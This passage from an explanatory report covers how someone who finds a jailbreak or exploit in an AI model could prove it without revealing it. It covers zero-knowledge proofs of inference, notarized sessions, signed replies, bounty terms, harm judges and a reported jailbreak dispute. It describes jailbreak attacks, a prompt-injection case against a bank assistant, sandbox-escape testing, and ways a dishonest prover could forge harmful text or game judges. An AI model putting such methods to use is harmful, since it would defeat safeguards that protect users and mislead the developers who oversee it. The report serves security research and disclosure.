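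Gidney uses the story of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework, to show how much it helps to know that a solution exists. The contest suggests that knowing this may not be enough. Its participants knew what Google had achieved, but according to Long and colleagues, no entry used the recording method until Schrottenloher had shown how to apply it to point addition. AI agents then adopted it quickly, and the leading design shrank from about 2,000 qubits to 1,168. This is weak evidence, because the contest was days old and had few participants when the paper came out.

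People also rediscover secrets without any announcement. The security consultant Marin Ivezic gives two examples in *The Coming CRQC Blackout*. In 1973, Clifford Cocks of British intelligence invented what became RSA, and academics reinvented it while his work was still classified. IBM discovered a code-breaking technique called differential cryptanalysis in 1974, and outsiders didn't find it until the late 1980s. Two months is much faster, but Schrottenloher had a published target, the team's earlier papers and years of relevant experience, and a single case can't show how much each of these helped.

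Nobody seems to have reported a case of the pressure Gidney worries about. The danger depends on what the secret is worth at the time. No quantum computer can yet run Google's attack, but an exploit for software in use is valuable immediately. Someone who finds a software exploit can at least publish a proof under a false name, although collecting a reward may reveal who they are.

Ivezic agrees with Gidney that open publication is better, but expects institutions to draw a different lesson. Outsiders worked out Google's secret because they had a claim that the circuit existed, exact figures and a series of papers to work from. A laboratory that publishes nothing gives them none of these, so lawyers and security officials may prefer silence. That would protect the method for longer, but would leave defenders with no warning. Goertzel, in *Google’s Quantum Crypto Paper Tells You Quite a Lot*,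 argues that any well-funded national laboratory could credibly reverse-engineer the circuit, and in the event a single academic author did so. If Goertzel is right, silence would mostly keep the public uninformed.

### Hints about software bugs

Google's experience is a poor guide to ordinary software bugs. The existence of such a small quantum circuit was news to experts, but an undiscovered flaw in a large program is no surprise. For software, the useful hints are the version, the class of bug and anything that narrows down its location.

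AI models now do much of the searching for flaws, and a few experiments measure how much hints help them. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) tested two models from 2025. Naming the flaw or its type helped both when they could generate only a little text. When they could generate more, it roughly doubled one model's success on hard tasks and made little difference to the other. Newer models may gain less from such hints if they can find more flaws unaided.

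Knowing a vulnerability's location also seems to matter. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) tested how well AI systems repair known vulnerabilities. One system's successful repairs fell from 53 to 32, and another's from 43 to 29, without information about the vulnerability, including its location. This is only indirect evidence, because repairing a known flaw is a different task from finding a hidden one.

Neither experiment gave a model what a zero-knowledge statement would reveal, such as a version, a broad class of bug and a step bound. A direct test would give some AI agents only the program and others both the program and the statement, then compare how long each group took to find the flaw. Until someone does this, nobody can say how much time a statement like the one for OpenSSL would save an attacker.

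### Patches, embargoes and later disclosure

A proof can persuade a vendor to start work on a patch, but users are still vulnerable until they install it. Coordinated disclosure therefore keeps the details private while the vendor writes the patch, and Trail of Bits recommends waiting another 30 days after its release. The delay gives users time to install the patch and makes it harder for unskilled attackers to copy the exploit. Publishing the details then lets defenders check old records for signs of the attack, look for the same mistake in other programs and test whether the patch works, none of which they can do if the proof is the only public evidence.

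Babbush and colleagues argue that withholding their quantum circuits was consistent with this practice, because people who find flaws often wait longer to publish when the flaw is in hardware or the fix requires a new technical standard. This is a reasonable argument for a long embargo. But nobody can move bitcoins whose keys are lost, so an embargo that lasted until every coin was safe would never end.

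If a proof is published before the patch, the details that help users protect themselves also help attackers. In 2014, administrators who couldn't update OpenSSL could rebuild it without the heartbeat feature. Giving that advice before the patch would have told attackers which feature was faulty, but without it many administrators could have done little except switch off their servers or wait.

A finder can avoid some of this by showing the proof only to the vendor at first, and publishing it only if the vendor refuses to act. Once a patch is out, keeping the exploit secret achieves much less, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. AI agents can help with this. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) studies agents that reproduce flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, from the patches that fixed them.

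## The measured cost of proving what an AI model did

To prove an attack on an AI model, a finder has to prove what the model did with a particular input. A model is a program, so a zkVM could run it in principle, but in practice it is too big. A language model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, it learned in training) does roughly 32 billion multiplications for every token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. A conversation of 1,500 tokens therefore takes about 48 trillion multiplications, while Google's run inside SP1 took only billions of processor cycles. Researchers have therefore designed systems specifically for proofs of inference, which show that a given model produced a given output from a given input.

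### An image with the wrong label

Image classifiers offer the simplest attack to state. Changes to a photograph that are too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it. If x₀ is a public photograph of a stop sign, the finder claims:

> I know an image x such that no pixel of x differs from x₀ by more than ε, and classifier M does not label x "stop sign".

This predicate is unambiguous. Suppose a tiny classifier uses two pixels, with brightness *a* and *b*, and outputs "stop sign" if 3*a* − 2*b* is more than 50. The original image has *a* = 100 and *b* = 120, which gives 60. With ε = 3, the finder can change the pixels to 97 and 123, which gives 45 and the wrong label. The circuit checks two differences, to confirm that neither pixel changed by more than 3, and one sum, to confirm that the label is wrong. A real classifier needs millions of sums of the same kind.

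Tools exist for proving in zero knowledge that a hidden adversarial image fools a model. One is zkCNN, which has specialized protocols for convolutions, the operation that applies the same small filter all over a picture, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). But there seems to be no published proof of this kind. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) describes a related case, in which a model's owner watermarks it by training it to mislabel a secret set of images, rather than finding images it already mislabels. The paper describes how the owner could use a zero-knowledge argument to prove this to the public.

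*Certified but Private* (2026) proves the opposite claim, that no change within a given limit can alter the label of a particular input. Its system, PANDA, keeps the classifier's weights secret.

Low demand may explain the gap. Hiding x protects very little, because the statement gives x₀ and ε, and anyone who has the classifier can usually find such an image with standard methods.

### The claim for a language model

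A jailbreak is a prompt or procedure that makes a model give output its safeguards should prevent. The claim is:

> I know a prompt x such that model M outputs y and judge J accepts y.

The judge J is a program or a second model that decides whether the output y counts as harmful. Choosing a judge is a separate problem. Both x and y must stay secret, because x is the attack and y may be instructions for something dangerous. In the simplest case, the weights of M and J are public.

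Most existing systems do the opposite, keeping the model's weights secret and making the prompt and output public. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a company sells access to a model and the customer wants to know that the company hasn't switched to a cheaper one. The public statement contains the prompt, the output, the model's architecture and a commitment to its weights. The secret witness consists of the weights and any intermediate values the proof needs.

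### Multiplying matrices

Most of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a prover claims this:

> [1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50]

The semicolons separate rows. A verifier can check the result with random weightings instead of redoing the multiplication. Weighting the rows of the first matrix by 1 and 2 and adding them gives (7, 10). Weighting the columns of the second by 1 and 3 and adding them gives (23, 31). If the result is right, its entries, weighted the same way, must add up to 7 × 23 + 10 × 31 = 471, and they do. If the prover had changed the 22 to 23, the total would be 474.

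The sumcheck protocol then reduces that sum to a single product. The prover sends the polynomial g(t) = (7 + 3t)(23 + 8t), which equals the first product at t = 0 and the second at t = 1. The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 471 and picks a random t, say 5. The verifier then only has to check that g(5) = 22 × 63 = 1,386, where the prover's commitments to the matrices fix the 22 and the 63. A prover defending a false total would have to send a different quadratic, which could match g at no more than two values of t. With longer lists, each round halves the length, so lists of 5,120 numbers take 13 rounds.

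*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that proves the computation in all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. For a run of 4,096 tokens, one of the larger matrix products in each layer takes about 580 billion multiplications, but the proving work grows with the size of the two input matrices, which together hold only about 160 million numbers.

### Softmax and normalization

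Circuits for these proofs can only add and multiply, but a language model also needs exponentials, divisions and square roots. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score in a list and divides each result by their total, which turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. Normalization uses a square root to rescale a list so that its numbers stay about the same size from layer to layer.

Proof systems look up results such as exponentials in public tables. In a table like Sable's, the highest score gets 1,024, and a score one unit lower gets 377, which is 1,024/*e* rounded. These values give proportions of 73.09 and 26.91 per cent, compared with exact proportions of 73.11 and 26.89 per cent. Wang (2026) used tables of 65,536 entries for softmax and normalization in *NanoZK* and found almost no effect on how well the models predicted text.

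To check that every result comes from the table, Sable adds up fractions, much as many zkVMs do for memory. Sable calculates modulo a prime *p* of about 2.1 billion, but proving 16,384 tokens takes about 700 billion lookups, so a cheating prover could use the same false entry *a* exactly *p* times. The fractions for that entry would add up to *p*/(x − *a*), which is 0 modulo *p*, and the check would miss it. Sable therefore splits the lookups into groups smaller than *p*.

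### A copy in whole numbers

Deployed models use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and the total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on how many requests it is processing, so the same prompt can produce slightly different scores. If the difference changes one token, every later token may change too.

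A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer. Most systems therefore prove the calculations of a fixed-point copy of the model, which stores every number as a whole number with an agreed position for the decimal point. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, the copy of Qwen2.5-32B and the original ranked the same next token as most likely at 86.3 per cent of positions. Copies of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

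A finder therefore can't record a conversation with the deployed model and prove it. If the mismatches were independent, the copy would reproduce a 1,000-token answer exactly with a probability of about 10^−64. The finder has to run the attack on the copy and prove the copy's answer. Many jailbreaks would probably still work, because the two models behave so similarly, but one that depends on exact scores might not. A vendor could also object that the flaw is in the copy. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many jailbreaks carry over.

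*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the copy by recording the floating-point run and proving randomly chosen parts of it, allowing each part a small rounding error. This can catch a company that switches models, but it works poorly for jailbreaks. Under the default settings, just under half of the generated tokens can break the sampling rule without detection, so a dishonest finder could write nearly half of the harmful answer. Lowering the limit to 10 per cent takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, or about 6.6 times the work. The finder could still write almost 100 tokens at the start of a 1,000-token answer, which may be enough to lead the model into the rest.

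*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also saves work by proving only a sample of a model's layers. The method scaled to a model with 70 billion parameters in a single run.

### Measured times

zkLLM, from 2024, was one of the first systems for large language models. It proved inference for models of up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, according to Solberg. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, with a proof of only 183 kB. *zkGPT* (2025), by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presents a system designed to let companies prove inference without revealing a model's parameters. It took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor for GPT-2, a very small model by current standards.

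In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve. Anthropic and its collaborators tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (about 17 billion of 400 billion). The table compares FlashProve's speeds, from Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), with Solberg's results and a measurement of a third system, DeepProve, from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026).

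| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 | 32 CPU threads | 526 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 398 s |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 84.7 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 | One H100 GPU | 59 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | One H100 GPU | about 223 s |

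Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. FlashProve's proof is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 threads. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove the tokens as to compute them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a ratio of 72 to 94 in GPU time for FlashProve. As recently as February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put the slowdown from zero-knowledge proofs at thousands of times.

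FlashProve's speed is less useful for jailbreaks than it looks. Solberg points out that each proof checks only one new token by default, the model's top-ranked token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. A 500-token answer would need 500 proofs, which would take about 78 minutes in batches of 24. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but it also accepts some tokens that weren't top-ranked.

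Other results are harder to compare. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 131 seconds for 512 tokens of a 13-billion-parameter model, but that time covers only the main operations. The start-up Attestable advertises 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, but according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by August 2026 it had published nothing that outsiders could use to reproduce the figure. Proving is far slower without a GPU. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 57 tokens per minute for a model with just 0.27 billion parameters.

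### Hiding the prompt

None of these systems can yet prove the jailbreak claim with both x and y hidden. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. The verifier needs the full prompt and answer, and the proof also exposes values from the run. Solberg warns that proving several customers' requests together would leak their prompts to one another. FlashProve, zkLLM and zkGPT hide the weights, but a finder attacking an open-weight model doesn't need them hidden. Liang and colleagues hide the weights too, but make the test text public. Song's system can also hide instructions the company adds to a prompt, but not the user's request.

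Wang's NanoZK comes closest, because the prompt can be part of the witness. The prompt stays secret only if it is hard to guess, and a jailbreak assembled from well-known phrases might not be. The model's answer is still public, and the system is slow. Wang measured complete layers only for very small models and projects that a proof for the smallest GPT-2 would take about 14 minutes on a GPU.

Hiding the prompt probably wouldn't add much proving work. FlashProve already masks the weights, and Solberg finds that FlashProve's proving time per token per active parameter is about the same as Sable's for Qwen2.5-32B. A finder could also wrap a Sable proof in a second, zero-knowledge proof, as Google did with its STARK. The second proof would have to cover 4.2 million hash operations, and the main part of that would take about 12 seconds at Solberg's measured speed. Solberg has built the hashing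 component but not the rest of the wrapper.

### An estimate for one jailbreak

Suppose a 500-token prompt gets a 1,000-token harmful answer from Qwen2.5-32B. The proof has to cover 1,499 tokens, because the model never processes the last token it produces. A judge model of the same size then processes the prompt, the answer and perhaps 200 tokens of instructions before giving a one-word verdict. That makes about 3,200 tokens to prove. Sable proves 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, and Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents. At that rate, 3,200 tokens would take about 72 seconds and cost about 5 cents.

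This estimate is a little optimistic, since short runs take longer per token. Padding both runs to 4,096 tokens gives a safer estimate and would also hide the lengths of the prompt and the answer. The two proofs would then take 185 seconds to produce, cost 13 cents, occupy 270 MiB and take 38 seconds to check.

The estimate leaves out the work of making the proofs zero-knowledge. It also leaves out the work of linking them, which requires the finder to show that the hidden text the judge approved is the same text the model produced. If the judge divides text into tokens differently from the model, the proof must also cover the conversion. Nobody seems to have built such a combined proof.

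A finder may want to show that a jailbreak works on many questions. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) bundles proofs of a model's outputs over a whole dataset into a single attestation. At the padded rate, 300 questions would take 15.4 hours on one GPU and cost about $38. Sable can prove four sequences together in 253 seconds instead of 370, which would reduce the time to about 10.5 hours, and 30 GPUs could then finish in about 20 minutes. Proof size is a bigger problem, because without batching or compression the proofs would fill 79 GiB and take more than three hours to check on one core.

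For the largest open-weight models, proving time depends more on the number of parameters in use than on the total. A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them in use for each token, should take about twice as long to prove per token as Maverick. At FlashProve's batch speed, 3,200 tokens would take about a minute, if FlashProve could handle texts that long and check every token strictly. The machine would also need perhaps 700 GB of memory, compared with about 290 GB for Maverick. But this rule doesn't hold for every system. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, yet Sable took almost as long to prove it as Qwen2.5-32B. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes ZK-DeepSeek, a DeepSeek model converted into a provable form with proofs of constant size.

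Long conversations are also harder to prove, because a model compares each token with all the earlier ones. In Sable, these comparisons make up about half of the work at 16,384 tokens. An attack on an AI agent that works for hours could involve much more text.

### One success or many

Language models usually choose each token at random, weighted by probability. A proof has to fix these random choices, so it includes a seed, a number that determines all of them. The proof therefore shows that the jailbreak worked once, with that seed, but not how often it works.

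A finder who picks the seed can keep trying seeds until one works, which is the grinding problem again. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds once in 1,000 tries. Only the successful run needs a proof, and a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as an ordinary run, so 1,000 tries take about as much computing as 20 to 25 proofs. Sable never picks a token that is less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the model's first choice, which limits the text a seed can produce. Over 1,000 tokens, though, a lucky seed can still produce very unlikely text.

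The finder could turn off random sampling so that the model always outputs the most likely token. But the proof would then apply to a setting that the deployed service may not use.

In a live proof, the vendor can supply the randomness after the finder has committed to the prompt, as in the MSP430 scheme. Sable already calculates the seed from the prompt, the weights and a number the client chooses. Solberg notes that a prover can refuse to continue until a favourable seed comes up, so the vendor must count the runs the finder abandons.

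Testing the jailbreak on several seeds gives an estimate of its success rate. If a vendor sends 20 seeds and the jailbreak works on all of them, the true rate is probably above 86 per cent, because a jailbreak with that rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance of working on all 20. Proving all 20 runs would take about an hour at the padded rate.

In a published proof, the seeds would have to come from a hash of the hidden prompt. A jailbreak that works half the time passes all 20 seeds about once in a million attempts. A cheat could keep making trivial changes to the prompt until one version passed, stopping each attempt at the first failure, which would take about two million ordinary runs. That might be affordable for someone hoping for a large bounty, so a published proof would need more seeds than a live one.

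## Proving an attack on a model that only its developer can run

All these estimates assume the finder has the model's weights. Most leading models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send prompts over the internet. Without the weights, the finder can't build a proof of inference.

Software vendors usually ship the binary to their customers, so someone who finds an exploit can run the binary offline as often as necessary and prepare the proof without the vendor noticing. Websites are an exception, and closed models resemble them. Someone attacking a closed model has to send the attack to the developer to find out whether it works.

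A dispute in June 2026 shows what an outsider would need to prove. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of an alleged jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. Fable 5 also has separate classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content, and requests in sensitive areas go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A screenshot can't show which model wrote the text, or even whether it came from Anthropic.

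### Notarized web sessions

Recording the connection doesn't help either. Under TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, the server attaches a checksum computed with a secret key that the client also holds. A finder who received a refusal could therefore replace it with a page of dangerous instructions and compute a matching checksum.

TLSNotary, an open-source project, prevents this by splitting the key between the finder and a second party, the notary:

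1. The finder and the notary jointly set up the connection using multi-party computation, so neither holds the whole key.
2. They encrypt the prompt and process the reply together, but only the finder can read the text.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the conversation.
4. The finder reveals chosen parts of the conversation and proves that they match the commitment.

To the server, this looks like an ordinary connection. The notary learns when the session took place and how long the messages were, but not their contents or which server sent them, according to TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The server's certificate later shows the verifier which website the reply came from.

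The finder can hide the prompt and still prove things about it. *DECO* (2019) describes how to prove a statement about hidden web data without the website's cooperation. TLSNotary's software can produce a hash commitment to part of a conversation, which the finder can then use in a general-purpose proof system. These tools might let the finder prove an attack without the closed model's weights. The notary would vouch for the closed model's reply, and the finder would prove only that an open-weight judge classifies the hidden reply as harmful, so the closed model's size wouldn't matter. Nobody seems to have built this combination, and it would also need some check on the prompt, because "repeat the following text" can get a model to output almost anything.

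Notarizing a session takes far less computation than proving inference. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) tested notarization on live commercial models. A first message to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 2.46 seconds with notarization and 1.80 seconds without it. By the 32nd message, the notarized time had risen to 6.61 seconds because each request resends the whole conversation.

Long prompts are a bigger problem. TLSNotary projects that each session requires uploading 25 MB of data, plus 10 MB for every kilobyte the finder sends and 40 KB for every kilobyte received. A 2 KB jailbreak prompt with a 4 KB answer would require uploading about 45 MB, but a prompt with 100 KB of examples would require about 1 GB. The public notary that Grigor and colleagues used accepted only 4 KB of outgoing data per session.

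Proxy mode is a faster alternative in which the notary passes the encrypted traffic to the server and the finder later proves what the traffic contained. In TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), proxy mode cut the time for a short exchange on a cable connection from 14.5 seconds to 1.6. The guarantee is weaker because it also depends on nobody tampering with the connection between the notary and the server. The developer may also block the notary if its traffic comes from a data centre.

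Anyone who checks a notarized session has to trust the notary. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains that a notary who colludes with the finder can invent the whole conversation. A government institute could avoid this problem by acting as the notary itself, but the public would still have to trust whoever did the job. Requiring signatures from several independent notaries makes collusion harder. Each notary would need its own session, so the finder would also have to make the jailbreak work several times.

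A finder can present one lucky success, because the notary has no record of failed attempts with other notaries and can't identify which of its own sessions were attempts at the same jailbreak. Grigor and colleagues also warn that someone could present an old session as new, which matters if the developer has since fixed the problem.

The method would stop working if a developer's servers stopped accepting TLS 1.2, the only version TLSNotary supports. PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group that develops TLSNotary, lists its work on the newer TLS 1.3 as paused.

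### Replies that the developer signs

A developer could make the notary unnecessary by signing its model's replies. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes adding one field to each reply that contains a signature over hashes of the request and the answer. Models often send answers in pieces, so the scheme hashes each piece together with the result for the previous pieces. This prevents a finder from cutting off the end of an answer, where a filter might have intervened, and presenting the rest as complete.

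Signing takes very little computing, and the developer could no longer claim that the text came from somewhere else. The finder could publish the signature and the hashes while keeping the prompt and the answer private. But a signature shows only what the developer was willing to sign. Guan says explicitly that it doesn't prove which weights ran or that there was no hidden prompt.

Signatures would also protect honest finders who reach a model through a reseller. Guan cites an audit of unofficial services claiming to offer well-known models, in which 45.83 per cent of the tested connections failed a check of the model's identity. A finder using such a service could report a jailbreak of a model that never received the prompt.

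Guan has tested a prototype on a simulated service, but no major developer seems to have adopted it. Customers would benefit from signed replies, but a developer might hesitate to sign evidence of its own model's failures.

### Weight commitments

A signature does not show which weights produced the answer, but a proof of inference from the developer would. In the system Wang describes, an auditor supplies a prompt, receives the answer with a proof, and checks the proof against the developer's published commitment to the model's weights.

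The developer can refuse to make the proof if the answer is embarrassing, though a contract or regulation could require proofs on request. Even then, an honest developer might be unable to prove the exact answer that the finder received, because most systems prove the computation of a fixed-point copy of the model, whose output can differ from the original's.

A commitment to the weights also doesn't cover the rest of the service. The developer could commit to the system prompt (the standing instructions it adds to every conversation) and include it in the proof. Each classifier and the rule for switching to another model would need their own commitments and proofs. Without these, the proof shows what the model alone can produce, but not that the text would reach a user.

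### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter, and sign a fingerprint that identifies the program. If the fingerprint covers the weights, the system prompt and the classifiers, one signature identifies the whole service. Grigor and colleagues estimate that running a computation this way makes it at most about 30 per cent slower.

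Verifiers then have to trust the chip maker, and attackers have extracted signing keys from such chips. Someone with a stolen key could sign a false statement. Grigor and colleagues also think it is infeasible for most large services to rebuild their systems around this hardware.

A finder can use trusted hardware without the developer's help, as a relay that records the conversation and signs it. In tests, this added at most 20 per cent to the response time. But the relay handles the jailbreak unencrypted, and its signature proves no more about the model than a notary's does.

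| Evidence | Model version | System prompt | Filters | Does the developer see the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notarized session | Only the name the server gives | Not identified | Not identified, but the reply got past them | Yes |
| Signed reply | The name the developer signs | Not identified | Not identified, but the reply got past them | Yes |
| Weight commitment and proof | Fixed | Fixed only with its own commitment | Fixed only with separate proofs | Yes |
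| Trusted hardware run by the developer | Fixed if the fingerprint covers the weights | Fixed if covered | Fixed if covered | Not necessarily |

The last column shows the main difference from software. A zero-knowledge proof can still hide the prompt from the public, a rival or a government, but the developer received it as ordinary text when the finder tested it. The finder may be relying on the developer not to find one conversation among millions. That is risky, because publishing the evidence gives the developer a reason to look, and a notarized session's date and message lengths would narrow the search. After Pliny's screenshots appeared, Anthropic reviewed recent usage for signs of a successful attack.

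Trusted hardware could hide the prompt from the developer as well. But it would stop the developer from monitoring conversations for misuse, so developers of powerful models have a good reason not to offer it to strangers.

### Handing over the prompt

The simplest alternative is to give the prompt to someone who can run the model, as in bounty programs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, offered $25,000 for a single prompt that gets the model to answer five biology safety questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. A non-disclosure agreement covers the prompts, answers and findings. In July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and made the program permanent but kept it private.

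These terms are close to a predicate because they fix the questions, the starting conditions and the number of prompts, but they don't define a successful answer precisely enough for a circuit to check. OpenAI also has little use for a proof, since it can run the prompt itself and read the result.

Anthropic's terms are even harder to reconcile with keeping an exploit hidden. Under its May 2026 bug bounty policy, the company doesn't pay for reports it can't reproduce, and testers must label their requests so that it can identify them. The policy covers ordinary software flaws, and Anthropic asks people to email jailbreaks separately, with enough detail to replicate them. The policy also forbids researchers to demand payment as a condition of disclosure, which would rule out the escrow and contingent payments described earlier. Researchers need written permission even to reveal that a flaw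 exists, so publishing a zero-knowledge proof without it would break the rules too.

Private reproduction has another advantage, which became clear soon after the dispute over Pliny's screenshots. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating an exploit.

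When Anthropic reran the tests on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. The company trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

A zero-knowledge proof would have helped little here. Both sides accepted that the technique had worked, but they disagreed about how much it mattered. Judging that required the prompts and outputs, because someone had to try the same task on weaker models.

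Private reproduction is weak evidence for everyone else because they have to trust the people who do it. Anthropic was judging a flaw in its own product while that product was off the market. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, also tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong, but this claim also comes from Anthropic. The security expert Katie Moussouris said that she was the only outside expert to have read the Amazon report. *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* (Lyons, 2026) reports her view that the supposed jailbreak was just the request "Fix this code", which other outsiders had no way to check.

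Government institutes are probably best placed to check serious jailbreaks, because they can test a model without a commercial stake in the result. Before Fable 5's release, the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test its safeguards, and Anthropic says no tester had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of tasks. An institute could also give a finder some protection by confirming a jailbreak before the developer decides whether to pay. But unless the institute has its own copy of the model, its tests go through the developer's servers as well.

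### Open-weight models and attacks that transfer

With an open-weight model, the finder has everything needed to prove that an attack works without showing it to the developer. But anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. A criminal who can do that has little need for a jailbreak. The severity scale that Anthropic proposed after the Fable 5 episode follows similar reasoning, giving the lowest rating to any jailbreak that lets an attacker do no more than existing tools allow.

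For jailbreaks that extract dangerous information, it is largely true that proofs are most feasible where they matter least. This is much less true when the attacker wants to control somebody else's copy of a model. Suppose a bank uses an open-weight model as an assistant that can make transfers. An attacker can't move the bank's money by fine-tuning a private copy, but might by sending the bank's assistant a malicious message. A finder could prove such an attack with the public weights if the bank shared its system prompt and transfer rules. The same goes for an open-weight classifier that a company uses as a filter, since an attacker can't retrain the company's copy.

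Some attacks also transfer: a prompt developed on an open-weight model works on closed ones too. A finder might prove that one hidden prompt breaks five open-weight models from different developers. For models of the size discussed in the previous section, this would take about 15 minutes of computing at the padded rate given there, not counting the extra work of keeping the prompt secret. The proof would give other developers reason to worry, but it wouldn't establish that their models are vulnerable, especially if they use separate classifiers.

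To show that the attack transfers, the finder could use the same prompt in a notarized session with a closed model, then prove that the two hidden prompts are identical. By then, the closed model's developer would have the prompt in its logs.

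## Deciding what counts as a harmful output

Proving a jailbreak requires a judge that recognises harmful answers, whereas proving a break-in to the door program only requires a test for the words "door open". The estimates of proving time assumed that the judge's verdict was correct. That verdict matters more than usual in a zero-knowledge proof, because only the prover reads the answer.

The judge also needs the request that the model was answering. If the hidden prompt could be anything, a finder could ask for the capital of France and truthfully prove that the model didn't refuse. The public statement should therefore include a request that the model ought to refuse, and the hidden prompt should have to contain that request word for word.

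That still leaves a choice of tests:

| Test | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | The answer contains none of the listed phrases | Whether it answers the question or even makes sense |
| Classifier trained to recognise harm | The classifier's score is above the threshold | Whether a person would agree |
| General-purpose model with a rubric | That model, following that rubric, said yes | Whether a person or another model would agree |
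| Match with a sealed answer | The answer contains one particular fact in the expected form | Whether the rest is right, and whether the fact came from the prompt |
| Harmless stand-in | The method overcomes one artificial restriction | Whether it overcomes the restrictions that matter |

### Looking for refusals

The simplest test looks for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" and counts any answer without them as a jailbreak. Comparing strings takes very few gates, and two parties will never disagree about the result. But the result may have little to do with harm. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, and the model instead warns parents to keep detergent away from them. The test counts this warning as a jailbreak because it contains no stock refusal.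 Among human-labelled answers, the same test counted every incoherent one as a success.

*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) compared keyword detection with human labels on 1,440 outputs. Keyword detection had a precision of about 60 per cent, so about two in five of the jailbreaks it reported weren't harmful. A prover could easily cheat this check, because any prompt that makes the model produce nonsense would pass.

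### Classifiers and judge models

Better judges appeared in 2024. The HarmBench benchmark has 400 harmful requests and a classifier, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to label answers. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) noticed that in many supposed jailbreaks, the model didn't refuse but said nothing useful. Their judge is a general-purpose model with a rubric for scoring whether an answer is a refusal, how specific it is and how convincing it is. They reported state-of-the-art agreement with human raters.

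Later tests have been less encouraging. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers from HarmBench:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | "Harmful" verdicts reversed by harmless additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 83.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 57.1% |
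| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 100% |

Recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises. In a proof, low precision lets harmless answers through, and low recall prevents honest finders from proving real jailbreaks. Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier wrongly accepts about 16 per cent of harmless answers. The three general-purpose models accept fewer, but they would reject many real jailbreaks. Some of those rejections may be because Gao didn't tune the models' instructions.

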